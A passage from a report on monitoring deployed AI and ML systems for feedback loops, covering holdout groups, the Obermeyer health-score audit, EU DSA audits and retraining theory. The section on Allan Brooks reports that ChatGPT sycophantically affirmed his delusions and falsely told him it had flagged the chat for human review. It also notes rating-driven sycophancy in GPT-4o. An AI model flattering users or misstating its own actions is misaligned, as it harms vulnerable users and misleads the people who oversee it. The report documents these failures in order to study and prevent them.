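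Vulnerable groups can be much smaller than 2%. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal intent in a given week and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania.

| Who suffers the harm | Rise in the overall average | People per group, using the average | People per group, examining the affected users separately |
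|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 2 points | 2 points | 3,800 | Not applicable |
| 2% of users, by 10 points | 0.2 points | 356,000 | 9,800 |
| 0.15% of users, by 10 points | 0.015 points | 63 million | 131,000 |

The company should define the groups it examines by information from before people used the system, such as age or answers to a sign-up questionnaire. If it instead picks out dependent users from their chats, and the chatbot makes people dependent, the two groups it compares will contain different sorts of people.

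Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each group at the 0.25% level is a simple remedy, but it increases the number of affected users needed per group to detect a ten-point rise from about 200 to about 370. Detecting the rise in the overall average would still take far more users.

### Outcomes, follow-up and tags

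Comparing a holdout group only on the success score will miss whatever the score misses. The comparison also needs an *independent outcome measure*, one that the system's actions can't raise without a real change in the outcome. For the fractions app, this could be a paper test that the company's software doesn't choose or mark. For police patrols, it could be a survey that asks residents about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they reported them.

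It is useful to list the ways the number could improve without benefiting anyone. Feng and colleagues list several ways a model's prediction could influence even a seemingly objective measure such as hospital readmissions. Emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit someone the model previously labelled high-risk. Patients may also leave the hospital system because of the model, and the hospital's records could then miss their later admissions elsewhere. Deaths in a national register would be harder to distort, but they are rarer, so using them would require a larger holdout.

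The definition also has to stay the same over time. Georgetown Law's (2025) commentary on OpenAI's mental health figures notes that OpenAI didn't describe its method in detail and that it warned later measurements might not be comparable. If OpenAI reported a lower figure next year, outsiders couldn't tell whether users were safer or the method had changed. The remedy, as with a revised judge for an AI agent, is to use the old and new methods side by side for a while.

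Some harm takes so long to appear that a growing business can hide it by accident. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans every month, starting in January, and 10% of them default in their fourth month. At the end of April, 100 of January's loans have defaulted, out of 4,000 loans made so far, so the lender's dashboard shows a default rate of 2.5%. Following January's borrowers as a group would show the true 10%. The group should include people who have closed their accounts, because the people a system harms may be the first to leave.

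In the meantime, the team has to use quicker proxies, such as missed first payments. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) recommends later checking such proxies against the real outcomes in a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. The unflagged cases show what the proxy missed.

The team also needs to know which records the system has influenced. A tag on each record could store:

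- the model's version and its forecast
- whether a person saw the forecast before deciding
- what that person did, and whether chance played a part in the choice
- the probability of that action, if known

For a police department, the tag would show whether officers found a crime because a forecast had sent them to the area. Analysts could then weight the record correctly or leave it out of the next training set. Without tags, they would face the same problem The Markup had with PredPol's forecasts.

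Naveed and colleagues propose a similar method for tracing faults, in which a shared identifier follows each request from the input data to its eventual outcome. But the system may still have influenced a record that isn't tagged. A doctor who has used a model for a year may treat patients differently even on days when it is switched off.

### The people who go without

A holdout group denies some people a system the company believes is good for them. That is a strong objection when there is already solid evidence of benefit. Before then, nobody knows which group is better off. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise and use it to justify randomised trials. A company that gives everyone an untested system is also experimenting on people, but it learns much less without a comparison group.

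The holdout can usually be small. When the system has a million users, the ability to detect harm depends mainly on the holdout's size, and about 1,800 people are enough to distinguish a 10% rate of bad outcomes from a 12% rate. If the system prevents two bad outcomes per 100 people, a holdout of that size will suffer about 36 that it could have avoided. Without a holdout, the company might never find out that the system was instead causing two per 100, or 20,000 among its million users.

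Holdouts also cost money. If the system earns an extra $5 a year per user, a holdout of 1,800 users costs $9,000 a year, while one of 356,000 costs nearly $1.8 million. Engineers also have to maintain an old version or some other alternative. These costs are another reason to examine vulnerable groups separately.

The company should decide in advance what result would end the holdout. If it runs an ordinary 5% significance test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm will rise well above 5%, so it needs a control chart or another method designed for repeated checks.

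Some features are too important to withhold from users for a test. Few people would accept a trial that switched off a chatbot's response to suicidal messages, although a company could reasonably compare two versions of that response. Consent is harder to settle. Patients in a medical trial normally agree to take part, whereas app users seldom know they are in a test. Telling users would be fairer, but some might then behave differently.

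A staggered rollout leaves no one out permanently. For example, a health service could introduce a model at two of its twelve hospitals each month, in random order, and compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting. This is easy to defend when the service couldn't have installed the model everywhere at once. But the comparison ends when the last hospital gets the model, so it would miss a harm that takes two years to develop.

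Randomising hospitals also requires more patients, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. In a simple comparison of two groups of hospitals, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how similar results are within a hospital. With 500 patients per hospital and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 6. The required sample then rises from 3,800 patients per group to about 23,000, or 46 hospitals per group. A trial with twelve hospitals would detect only a much larger harm.

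Feng and colleagues mention another substitute, an encouragement design, in which the hospital leaves the model available to everyone but randomly encourages some clinicians to use it. No one loses access, but the design works only if the encouragement changes what clinicians do.

### When a warning reaches nobody

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced through conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion lasted about three weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the more than one million words of transcripts and published an analysis that October, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

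Adler ran some of OpenAI's safety classifiers on the conversation. OpenAI had developed them with the MIT Media Lab and made them public in March 2025, before Brooks's crisis began. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

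It isn't clear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time. Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the company hadn't said it used them. Adler told Nolan (2025) that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Either OpenAI had a detector it wasn't using, or the detector's results didn't lead anyone to step in.

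Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological impact and offered to send the transcripts. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked for his report to go to the Trust & Safety or legal team, OpenAI sent him a general message about hallucination and encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. The same kind of rating had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic the month before.

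OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is now suing the company.

The classifier results come from a single conversation that Adler already knew had gone badly, so they don't show how often the classifiers would flag harmless chats. That rate matters a lot when the problem is rare. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and 1% of everyone else. If 0.07% of a million users are affected, it will flag 630 of them along with about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 17 will be correct.

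A company could respond to every flag with an easy, harmless step, such as suggesting a break or a new chat, and have trained staff look at the most serious cases. Adler recommends both such nudges and better-staffed support teams, while acknowledging that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages. The company needs to decide beforehand who receives each warning, how soon they must look at it, and whether they can pause or roll back the system without asking the team whose score depends on it.

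Human review can become a corrupted score too. People who tire of checking an AI agent's requests may approve them without paying attention, and those approvals can then become training data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this risk in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

### What production teams actually monitor

Published practice falls well short of these measures. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring deployed machine-learning systems, including academic papers, tool websites and studies of practitioners. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 included tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine included tests in live production. The evidence was especially limited for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites.

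Most monitoring focuses on the model and its immediate inputs and outputs. Sources most often covered operational performance (such as speed and error rates), changes in the inputs or predictions, and safety. Effects on users and the business received less attention. No source covered the whole system, from the incoming data to the consequences of its decisions.

Changes in the data are easy to detect but hard to interpret. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, gives the example of a website whose logs show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have skewed the figures, a competitor's sale might have drawn younger users away, or a fault might have corrupted the logs. If there is a feedback loop, the site's own model might also have caused the drop by no longer showing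 younger users anything they wanted. A drift alarm can't distinguish this explanation from the other three, but a holdout group could.

Naveed and colleagues also found that teams are better at detecting problems than at explaining or fixing them. The most commonly reported difficulty was working out which part of a system had caused a fault (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). The main automatic responses were blocking unacceptable outputs and retraining the model, although retraining can stop the alerts without fixing the problem, as in the radiotherapy example.

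The review lists downstream feedback loops among the problems that existing tools don't solve, along with monitoring a system while retraining and other interventions change its data. A company will therefore find few tested tools for detecting a self-confirming loop, even where the law requires monitoring after release. Some large companies may have better unpublished methods, which the review could not include.

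## What can an outside audit show?

A company usually starts its monitoring with numbers it already collects. An outside auditor can compare the system's output with a measure the system wasn't designed to improve. In American health care, one such comparison exposed a serious mistake in a product that looked accurate by its own standard.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which scored patients from the previous year's insurance claims without using race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above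 the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The product predicted medical spending, and did so well. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found very little bias.

The researchers compared illness instead, using diagnoses and laboratory results from the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia at the same score. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably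 because of barriers to care and problems in how doctors treated them. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

To measure the effect on places in the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping the healthiest White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but no hospital could have made those swaps at the time, because choosing them required illness data recorded after the software had produced its scores.

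A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of claims data and change only what they predicted:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
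| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last model was the best of the three at identifying sick patients, but a company that judged them by cost would have rejected it because it was the worst at identifying expensive ones. Doctors also did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

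The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because this was a test, the 84% doesn't measure any change in patients' care. The manufacturer hoped to include such improvements in a later release.

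### What more would show a loop

Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the score was a bad proxy for illness, but they did not show a feedback loop. A loop is possible because each year's score depends on the previous year's claims, and joining the programme changes a patient's claims. To show one, an auditor would need evidence that joining the programme alters later scores, and that the gap between score and illness persists or grows as a result.

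It isn't clear which way such a loop would run. These programmes save money by preventing some emergencies, but they also increase spending on primary care and help at home. If a patient's total spending rises, the patient looks costlier the next year and keeps their place, while equally ill people outside the programme still look cheap. If total spending falls, the patient drops down the ranking and makes room for someone else, so the loop partly corrects itself.

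An auditor could test this by following patients whose scores fell just above and just below the 97th percentile. The two groups should be almost equally ill at the start, but the hospital automatically puts forward only the higher-scoring group for the programme. If the groups' later scores diverged without a matching difference in illness, the programme would be influencing who is selected for it in future. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the hospital's records, so the auditor would probably need data from many hospitals.

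### Test accounts, donated data, logs and experiments

Social media is harder to audit in this way because the system and the user influence each other all day. An auditor needs to measure the influence in each direction to know how strong the loop is.

Suppose that watching one extra dieting video leads a feed to recommend 0.8 more of them, and that a user watches half of any extra recommendations. The user then watches 0.4 more videos because of the first, 0.16 more because of those, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or about 1.7 videos for every one the user chose independently. If the user watched only a tenth of the extra recommendations, the total would be about 1.1. The feed responds to each view in the same way in both cases, so studying the feed alone can't distinguish a strong loop from a weak one.

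Auditors can measure how a feed responds by using test accounts, which are automated accounts that imitate users. The auditor scripts everything the account does, so unknown preferences can't explain what the feed shows it. The auditor can also check the platform's explanations against what the account actually did. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of TikTok accounts that had never left a comment. TikTok told them that 34% of their videos appeared because "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on those explanations would have been misled about why the videos appeared.

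But a test account can't develop an eating disorder or a new political opinion. The results can also depend on small decisions, such as how long each session lasts. Other methods bring in real people, and studies from earlier sections show how well each one separates the system's influence from their choices:

| Method | Study and result | Does it separate the system's influence from the user's choices? | What it can miss |
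|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Watts's YouTube bots saw less partisan videos when they followed recommendations than when they copied real users | Yes, for the system's response to a fixed script | How people change |
| Data donated by users | Milli and colleagues compared ranked and recent tweets for 806 users and found more anger in the ranked ones | Partly: it isolates the ranking that day, but not its past influence on whom people followed | People who don't volunteer |
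| Internal logs | Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated Claude conversations and found above-average approval of risky ones | No, unless the company assigned something at random | How the same person would have rated a different reply |
| Experiment with the company | Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which cut time spent but not dislike of the other party | Yes, from the start of the experiment | Earlier influence, and changes in what creators post |
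| Experiment without the company | Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reduce hostile posts on X, and users became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Yes, from the start of the experiment | Scrolling in phone apps, and changes in what creators post |

Experiments give the best evidence about a loop's effect on people. Test accounts are cheaper and can run repeatedly, so they are useful for detecting changes in a feed. Logs cover the most people and the rarest harms, and they are much more informative if the company tags its records.

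### The audits that large platforms commission

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, and lets them choose the auditor. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

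The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial statements. Solarova and colleagues list its methods as inspecting documents, watching and repeating procedures, questioning people, and getting confirmation from third parties. These suit a process like invoice approval, which probably works the same way from month to month, but a feed that retrains on its users' behaviour may change in that time. KPMG acknowledged that it couldn't assess every change to TikTok's recommender, so it couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the audit period.

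As Deloitte notes, DSA audits must provide "reasonable" assurance, which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence. Yet in its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithms. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* shows how much the auditors' work varied. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. For Facebook, EY appears to have relied mainly on documents and a sample change to the recommender. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, cut back its planned tests because it lacked the necessary experts.

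Platforms also helped set the standard they had to meet. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had agreed not to offer Meta legal interpretations and used Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook took this to mean at least seven violations in a year. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option for a feed without profiling didn't stay switched on. EY's audit didn't mention this as a problem, though an auditor could have found it by using Facebook on a phone for a few days.

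Solarova and colleagues noticed a bad incentive in the four reports they compared. TikTok received unfavourable conclusions where KPMG admitted that it couldn't test something properly. YouTube passed the check on identifying children after EY reported validating its method "with reasonable accuracy", but EY didn't publish how it did this or what the accuracy was. The confidential versions may contain better evidence, but outsiders can't use it to judge the result.

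### What the auditors concluded about risk

The DSA also requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to children, health and public debate. In the first round, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for doing so. According to Albert, most of their opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments. Four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received no opinion on the main duties because the European Commission was already investigating them, and only X received a negative one.

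FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender and other systems affected these risks. X also told FTI it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating, so the change replaced an unfavourable opinion with none. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some EU rules for other kinds of audit require it.

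For the second round of audits, KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 79% of opinions on individual duties were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. No platform received a negative opinion on the rules specific to recommenders. Those rules require a platform to explain how it ranks content and to offer a feed without profiling, so a feed could satisfy them and still harm people.

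Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative opinion overall, so these audits aren't just a formality. Platforms most often fell short in how they notified people of decisions about content those people had reported. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions on individual duties, while all the opinions on individual duties that KPMG counted for X were positive or positive with comments. The share of positive opinions is therefore a poor guide to harm, and a platform can raise that share by changing its auditor instead of its service.

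### Where the Commission disagreed

A check on documents can miss harm, as TikTok's case shows. In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly showing people similar videos could harm their well-being even when no single video broke its rules. It rated the remaining risk from this and related problems as "Medium". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported this rating with figures on its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures can't show whether someone is getting five permitted videos in a row about loneliness. TikTok also described a model that spaces out similar videos, but didn't disclose how much repetition it allows.

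In November 2026, the Commission reached a different conclusion, faulting both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its efforts to reduce it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission had already objected to TikTok's addictive design in February, and TikTok called that objection a "categorically false" picture of its platform (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission also faulted Facebook and Instagram for features including infinite scrolling and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

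In these cases the Commission was disagreeing with the platforms, not overruling favourable audits, because the first-round auditors had given no opinion on how the three platforms handled systemic risk. The findings against TikTok are preliminary, so they don't settle whether its feed harmed people. An auditor could have added useful evidence by having a test account watch a video about dieting, then counting how many of the next 50 videos were on the same subject.

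Later reviews suggest that the process has improved more than the evidence. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law doubts that platforms' risk assessments in their present form can provide meaningful accountability. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* calls for measurable indicators that outsiders can check. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) note that the newest risk assessments and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. They also report that Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor but again refused to check ages across its whole site, although FTI had rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running.

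### The dispute over access

Critics say that audits like these lend approval to systems the auditor has barely tested. Audit firms defend withholding opinions during an investigation by saying that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that the law contains no such exemption, and that the duties under investigation are the ones where an audit matters most. Holznagel seems to be right on the practical point, since FTI reported its findings at X during an investigation.

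Companies usually give privacy, security and cost as reasons for limiting auditors' access. Privacy is a serious concern when the records are medical histories or private chats, but auditors can study such records without publishing them. Obermeyer and colleagues released their code with an artificial dataset and kept the patients' data private. Security is a good reason not to publish every detail of a ranking formula, because spammers could exploit them. For the same reason, the DSA lets platforms remove sensitive material from the public version of an audit. Cost matters more for a small lender than for a platform that already pays for hundreds of pages of audit reports a year.

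Access that depends on a company's goodwill can also disappear. Luca Belli co-founded what became Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team in 2017. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) recalls that social media companies were then starting to open internal data to outside researchers, hoping to prevent harm. No US law required them to continue. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month for it. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, in 2024.

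Belli's old team didn't last either. Twitter cut it at the start of the mass layoffs after Elon Musk's takeover, according to Gizmodo, and at least one former member suggested that the whole team was going. An internal team may know a system better than any outsider, but its employer can disband the team. Belli supports a legal right of access and helped develop the EU's rules for researchers. Belli also has a professional interest in the subject, having founded a responsible AI consultancy, according to Simon & Schuster's *Luca Belli*.

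Obermeyer and colleagues avoided much of this problem because a hospital that used the software held both the scores and the patients' records. They didn't need the manufacturer's permission and took no money from the company. A police department or a bank that buys a forecasting product could give an auditor similar access. Social media companies run their own systems and keep the records, so outsiders have no customer to ask for access.

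Chatbots are even harder to audit. Belli notes that outsiders can observe much of what a social media algorithm promotes, whereas only the user and the company see a private chat. Auditors may therefore have to ask users to donate their conversations, which is slow and works badly for rare harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, an auditor would need about 143,000 randomly chosen donors to expect 100 such users. Volunteers also aren't a random sample, and someone who believes a chatbot's delusional claims may see no reason to send the conversations to an auditor.

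## How is a loop corrected, and does retraining help?

When a team finds a loop, it usually retrains the model on fresh data. Retraining makes sense when the world has changed for outside reasons, such as an ageing population. It is much less reliable when the model caused the change, because the fresh data then contain the model's own effects.

### Where repeated retraining ends up

The standard theory comes from *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. It treats deployment as a map from a model, θ, to the data it brings about, D(θ). The map has *sensitivity* ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

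distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

The paper's opening example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them likelier to default. To put invented numbers on it, say that 10% of borrowers would default with no surcharge, and that each point of predicted risk adds half a point through higher interest:

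actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate.

The sensitivity is 0.5. The bank's old records show 10%, so its original model predicts 10%. The bank then retrains the model every year on the latest results.

| Year | Predicted | Actual | Error | Defaults caused by the surcharge, per 10,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 500 |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 points | 750 |
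| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% | 1.25 points | 875 |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1,000 |

The final forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the bank's pricing has caused half the defaults. Each retraining halved the forecast error but added defaults, so a bank that measured success by calibration would see steady improvement.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the sensitivity ε is less than γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function and β limits how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the sensitivity has to be below 1. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never converge. With a sensitivity of 1.2, the bank's predictions would rise from 10% to 22%, 36% and 54%, until nearly everyone defaulted. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever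 the model predicts at least a half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable model may also be a poor one, even judged only by its errors. At the bank's stable prediction of 20%, the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If the bank predicted 0% and charged nobody extra, 10% of borrowers would default and the average squared error would be 0.10. The 0% forecast is badly calibrated but performatively optimal, and retraining moves the bank away from it.

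In this case the optimal model is also best for borrowers, but that isn't generally true. In the paper's example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, the optimal model exaggerates the bias because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Stable and optimal models are close together when a model's influence is weak enough. When its influence is stronger, retraining can converge to the stable model with the highest error, according to work that Fybish and Susnjak review.

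*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) identifies another gap in the theory, which compares models with each other but not with having no model, and so can't define the harm that deployment caused. A real bank would learn about the 10% only from older records or from borrowers who paid the standard rate.

### Newer results on strong feedback

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that when outcomes have the same form as in the loan example, a fixed part plus a part that the model causes, two retrainings are enough to separate the parts. The bank's predictions rose by 5 points and then by 2.5, and the ratio of these steps, 0.5, is the strength of the feedback. The first prediction was 10%, so subtracting 0.5 × 10% from the second prediction of 15% leaves the fixed part, 10%. The bank could therefore discover by its third model that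 it was causing some of the defaults.

This check is easy to run, but it works only if nothing else changes. If a recession added one percentage point to the default rate in the second year, the predictions would be 10%, 15% and 18.5%. The bank would then calculate a feedback strength of 0.7 and a fixed part of 8%, and both would be wrong. Hardt notes that the method needs further assumptions when conditions change over time.

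Hardt also shows that *regularization*, here a penalty on large predictions, can make retraining converge under any amount of positive feedback. With a penalty of weight 1, the bank's prediction settles at 6.7% and the actual default rate at 13.3%. The default rate is below 20% because lower predictions mean lower interest rates. But the prediction is now half the actual rate, so a team that cared about calibration would probably remove the penalty.

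The paper's broader conclusion is that suitably controlled retraining eventually ranks items by quality, even if a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality. This requires the feedback to be about equally strong for everything being ranked. Suppose 12% of salaried borrowers default whatever the interest rate, while freelancers' default rate is 10% plus half the rate the model predicts for them. By Hardt's formula for uneven feedback, retraining settles on 12% for salaried borrowers and 20% for freelancers, so freelancers look riskier even though their default rate without feedback is lower. The proof also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, which doesn't happen if a lender rejects all freelancers.

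*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when feedback is strong, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known fast solution. Hardt avoids this difficulty by adding the penalty and assuming a simpler kind of feedback. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist, and offers guarantees for a mixture of models instead. All these results concern whether retraining settles down, but where it settles matters more to borrowers. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases.

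### Updating a clinical model

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulated retraining in intensive care, using about 31,000 hospital records. A model predicts which patients will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly marks someone as dying, doctors may switch to palliative care and the patient may die as a result. The record then matches the prediction, and the model is trained on it at the next update. The researchers trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 and updated them every year until 2019. They assumed the worst case, in which every patient wrongly marked as dying then dies.

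The models got worse at recognising which patients had really been dying. The researchers point out that the recorded outcomes can nevertheless make a deteriorating model look stable or even improving. Hospitals often check a new model with a *silent trial*, in which doctors don't see its predictions. Such a trial can't detect this problem because nobody acts on the predictions.

Some choices slowed the damage. A cut-off that wrongly marked 9% of survivors as dying gave better long-term results than the one that maximised F1, a standard accuracy score, which wrongly marked 19%. Simpler models also deteriorated less, since they were less able to memorise the false deaths. Frequent updates did much more harm when the researchers discarded old records than when they kept them.

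Hardt's results on language models that learn partly from their own output seem to support the opposite advice. Suppose a flawed model generates 90% of each round's new text, and the other 10% is real. If the developer trains only on the newest text, the original error shrinks to a tenth after 22 rounds. If the developer keeps all the earlier text, the same reduction takes about ten billion rounds. The results differ because Adam and colleagues started with clean data, while Hardt's developer started with flawed data. A team should therefore keep the data it has reason to trust, regardless of age.

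A model that works well can also spoil the data used to retrain it. When a warning saves someone's life, the record shows a patient with dangerous symptoms who survived. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 patients. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining cut AUC from 0.82 to 0.74, and retrained models tended to underestimate risk. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected a few patients the model classified as safe, so successful warnings may not explain the whole drop. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, likewise found that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration.

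### A repair in eight steps

Retraining should therefore come late in a repair, after the team has dealt with the data and the score. The evidence for the steps below varies in strength, and most of it comes from simulations of single steps.

1. Contain the harm. The bank stops retraining, so that no more of its own effects enter the model, and offers new borrowers the standard rate. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 was a comparable stopgap. Quick fixes can leave much of the problem in place, as the warnings to agents about their memories did, or push it somewhere less visible, as the filter on the booking chatbot did.

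2. Roll back to an earlier version. OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update is evidence that this can be fast, but not that users recovered. If the bank reinstates its original model, the default rate falls to 15%, not 10%. If yearly retraining then resumes, the rate climbs towards 20% again. The old model will also read today's credit files, which include defaults that the surcharge caused. An AI agent needs its old memory and instructions back as well as its old weights.

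3. Preserve the evidence. The bank needs every model version, each prediction, the interest rate each borrower paid and what happened next. Copying should start as soon as anyone suspects a loop, because a rollback may overwrite logs. Vaid and colleagues warn that without a record of which predictions staff acted on, a model's true effect may be impossible to measure. This step fails if nobody recorded those details, or if privacy rules require the company to delete them. The team responsible for the mistake also has a motive to lose the evidence, so someone else should hold a copy.

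4. Quarantine influenced data and memories. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, the most effective method was to drop every patient the model had predicted would die. On credit data, methods that tried to pick out individual false labels did no better than chance. Vaid and colleagues tried both dropping and flagging the patients whose care the model had changed, and neither fully repaired the retrained model. Dropping them probably removes many of the high-risk cases a model most needs. The bank has a worse problem, because it priced every loan with the model and would have only its old records left. Weighting can replace dropping when the team knows how likely each action was, as in the repair for police patrols. For agents, quarantine has to cover rejected cheats as well as accepted ones.

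5. Change the score or break the return path. If the bank capped its surcharge so that each point of predicted risk added only 0.1 points of default, retraining would settle at 11.1%. It could also judge the model by how many borrowers repay compared with those on the standard rate, instead of by calibration. The best evidence for changing the target is the test of an American health score that predicted illness as well as cost. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposes a "circuit breaker" to interrupt feedback loops in hospital data, but hasn't tested it. Another path may stay open, for example if other lenders see the defaults and raise their own rates.

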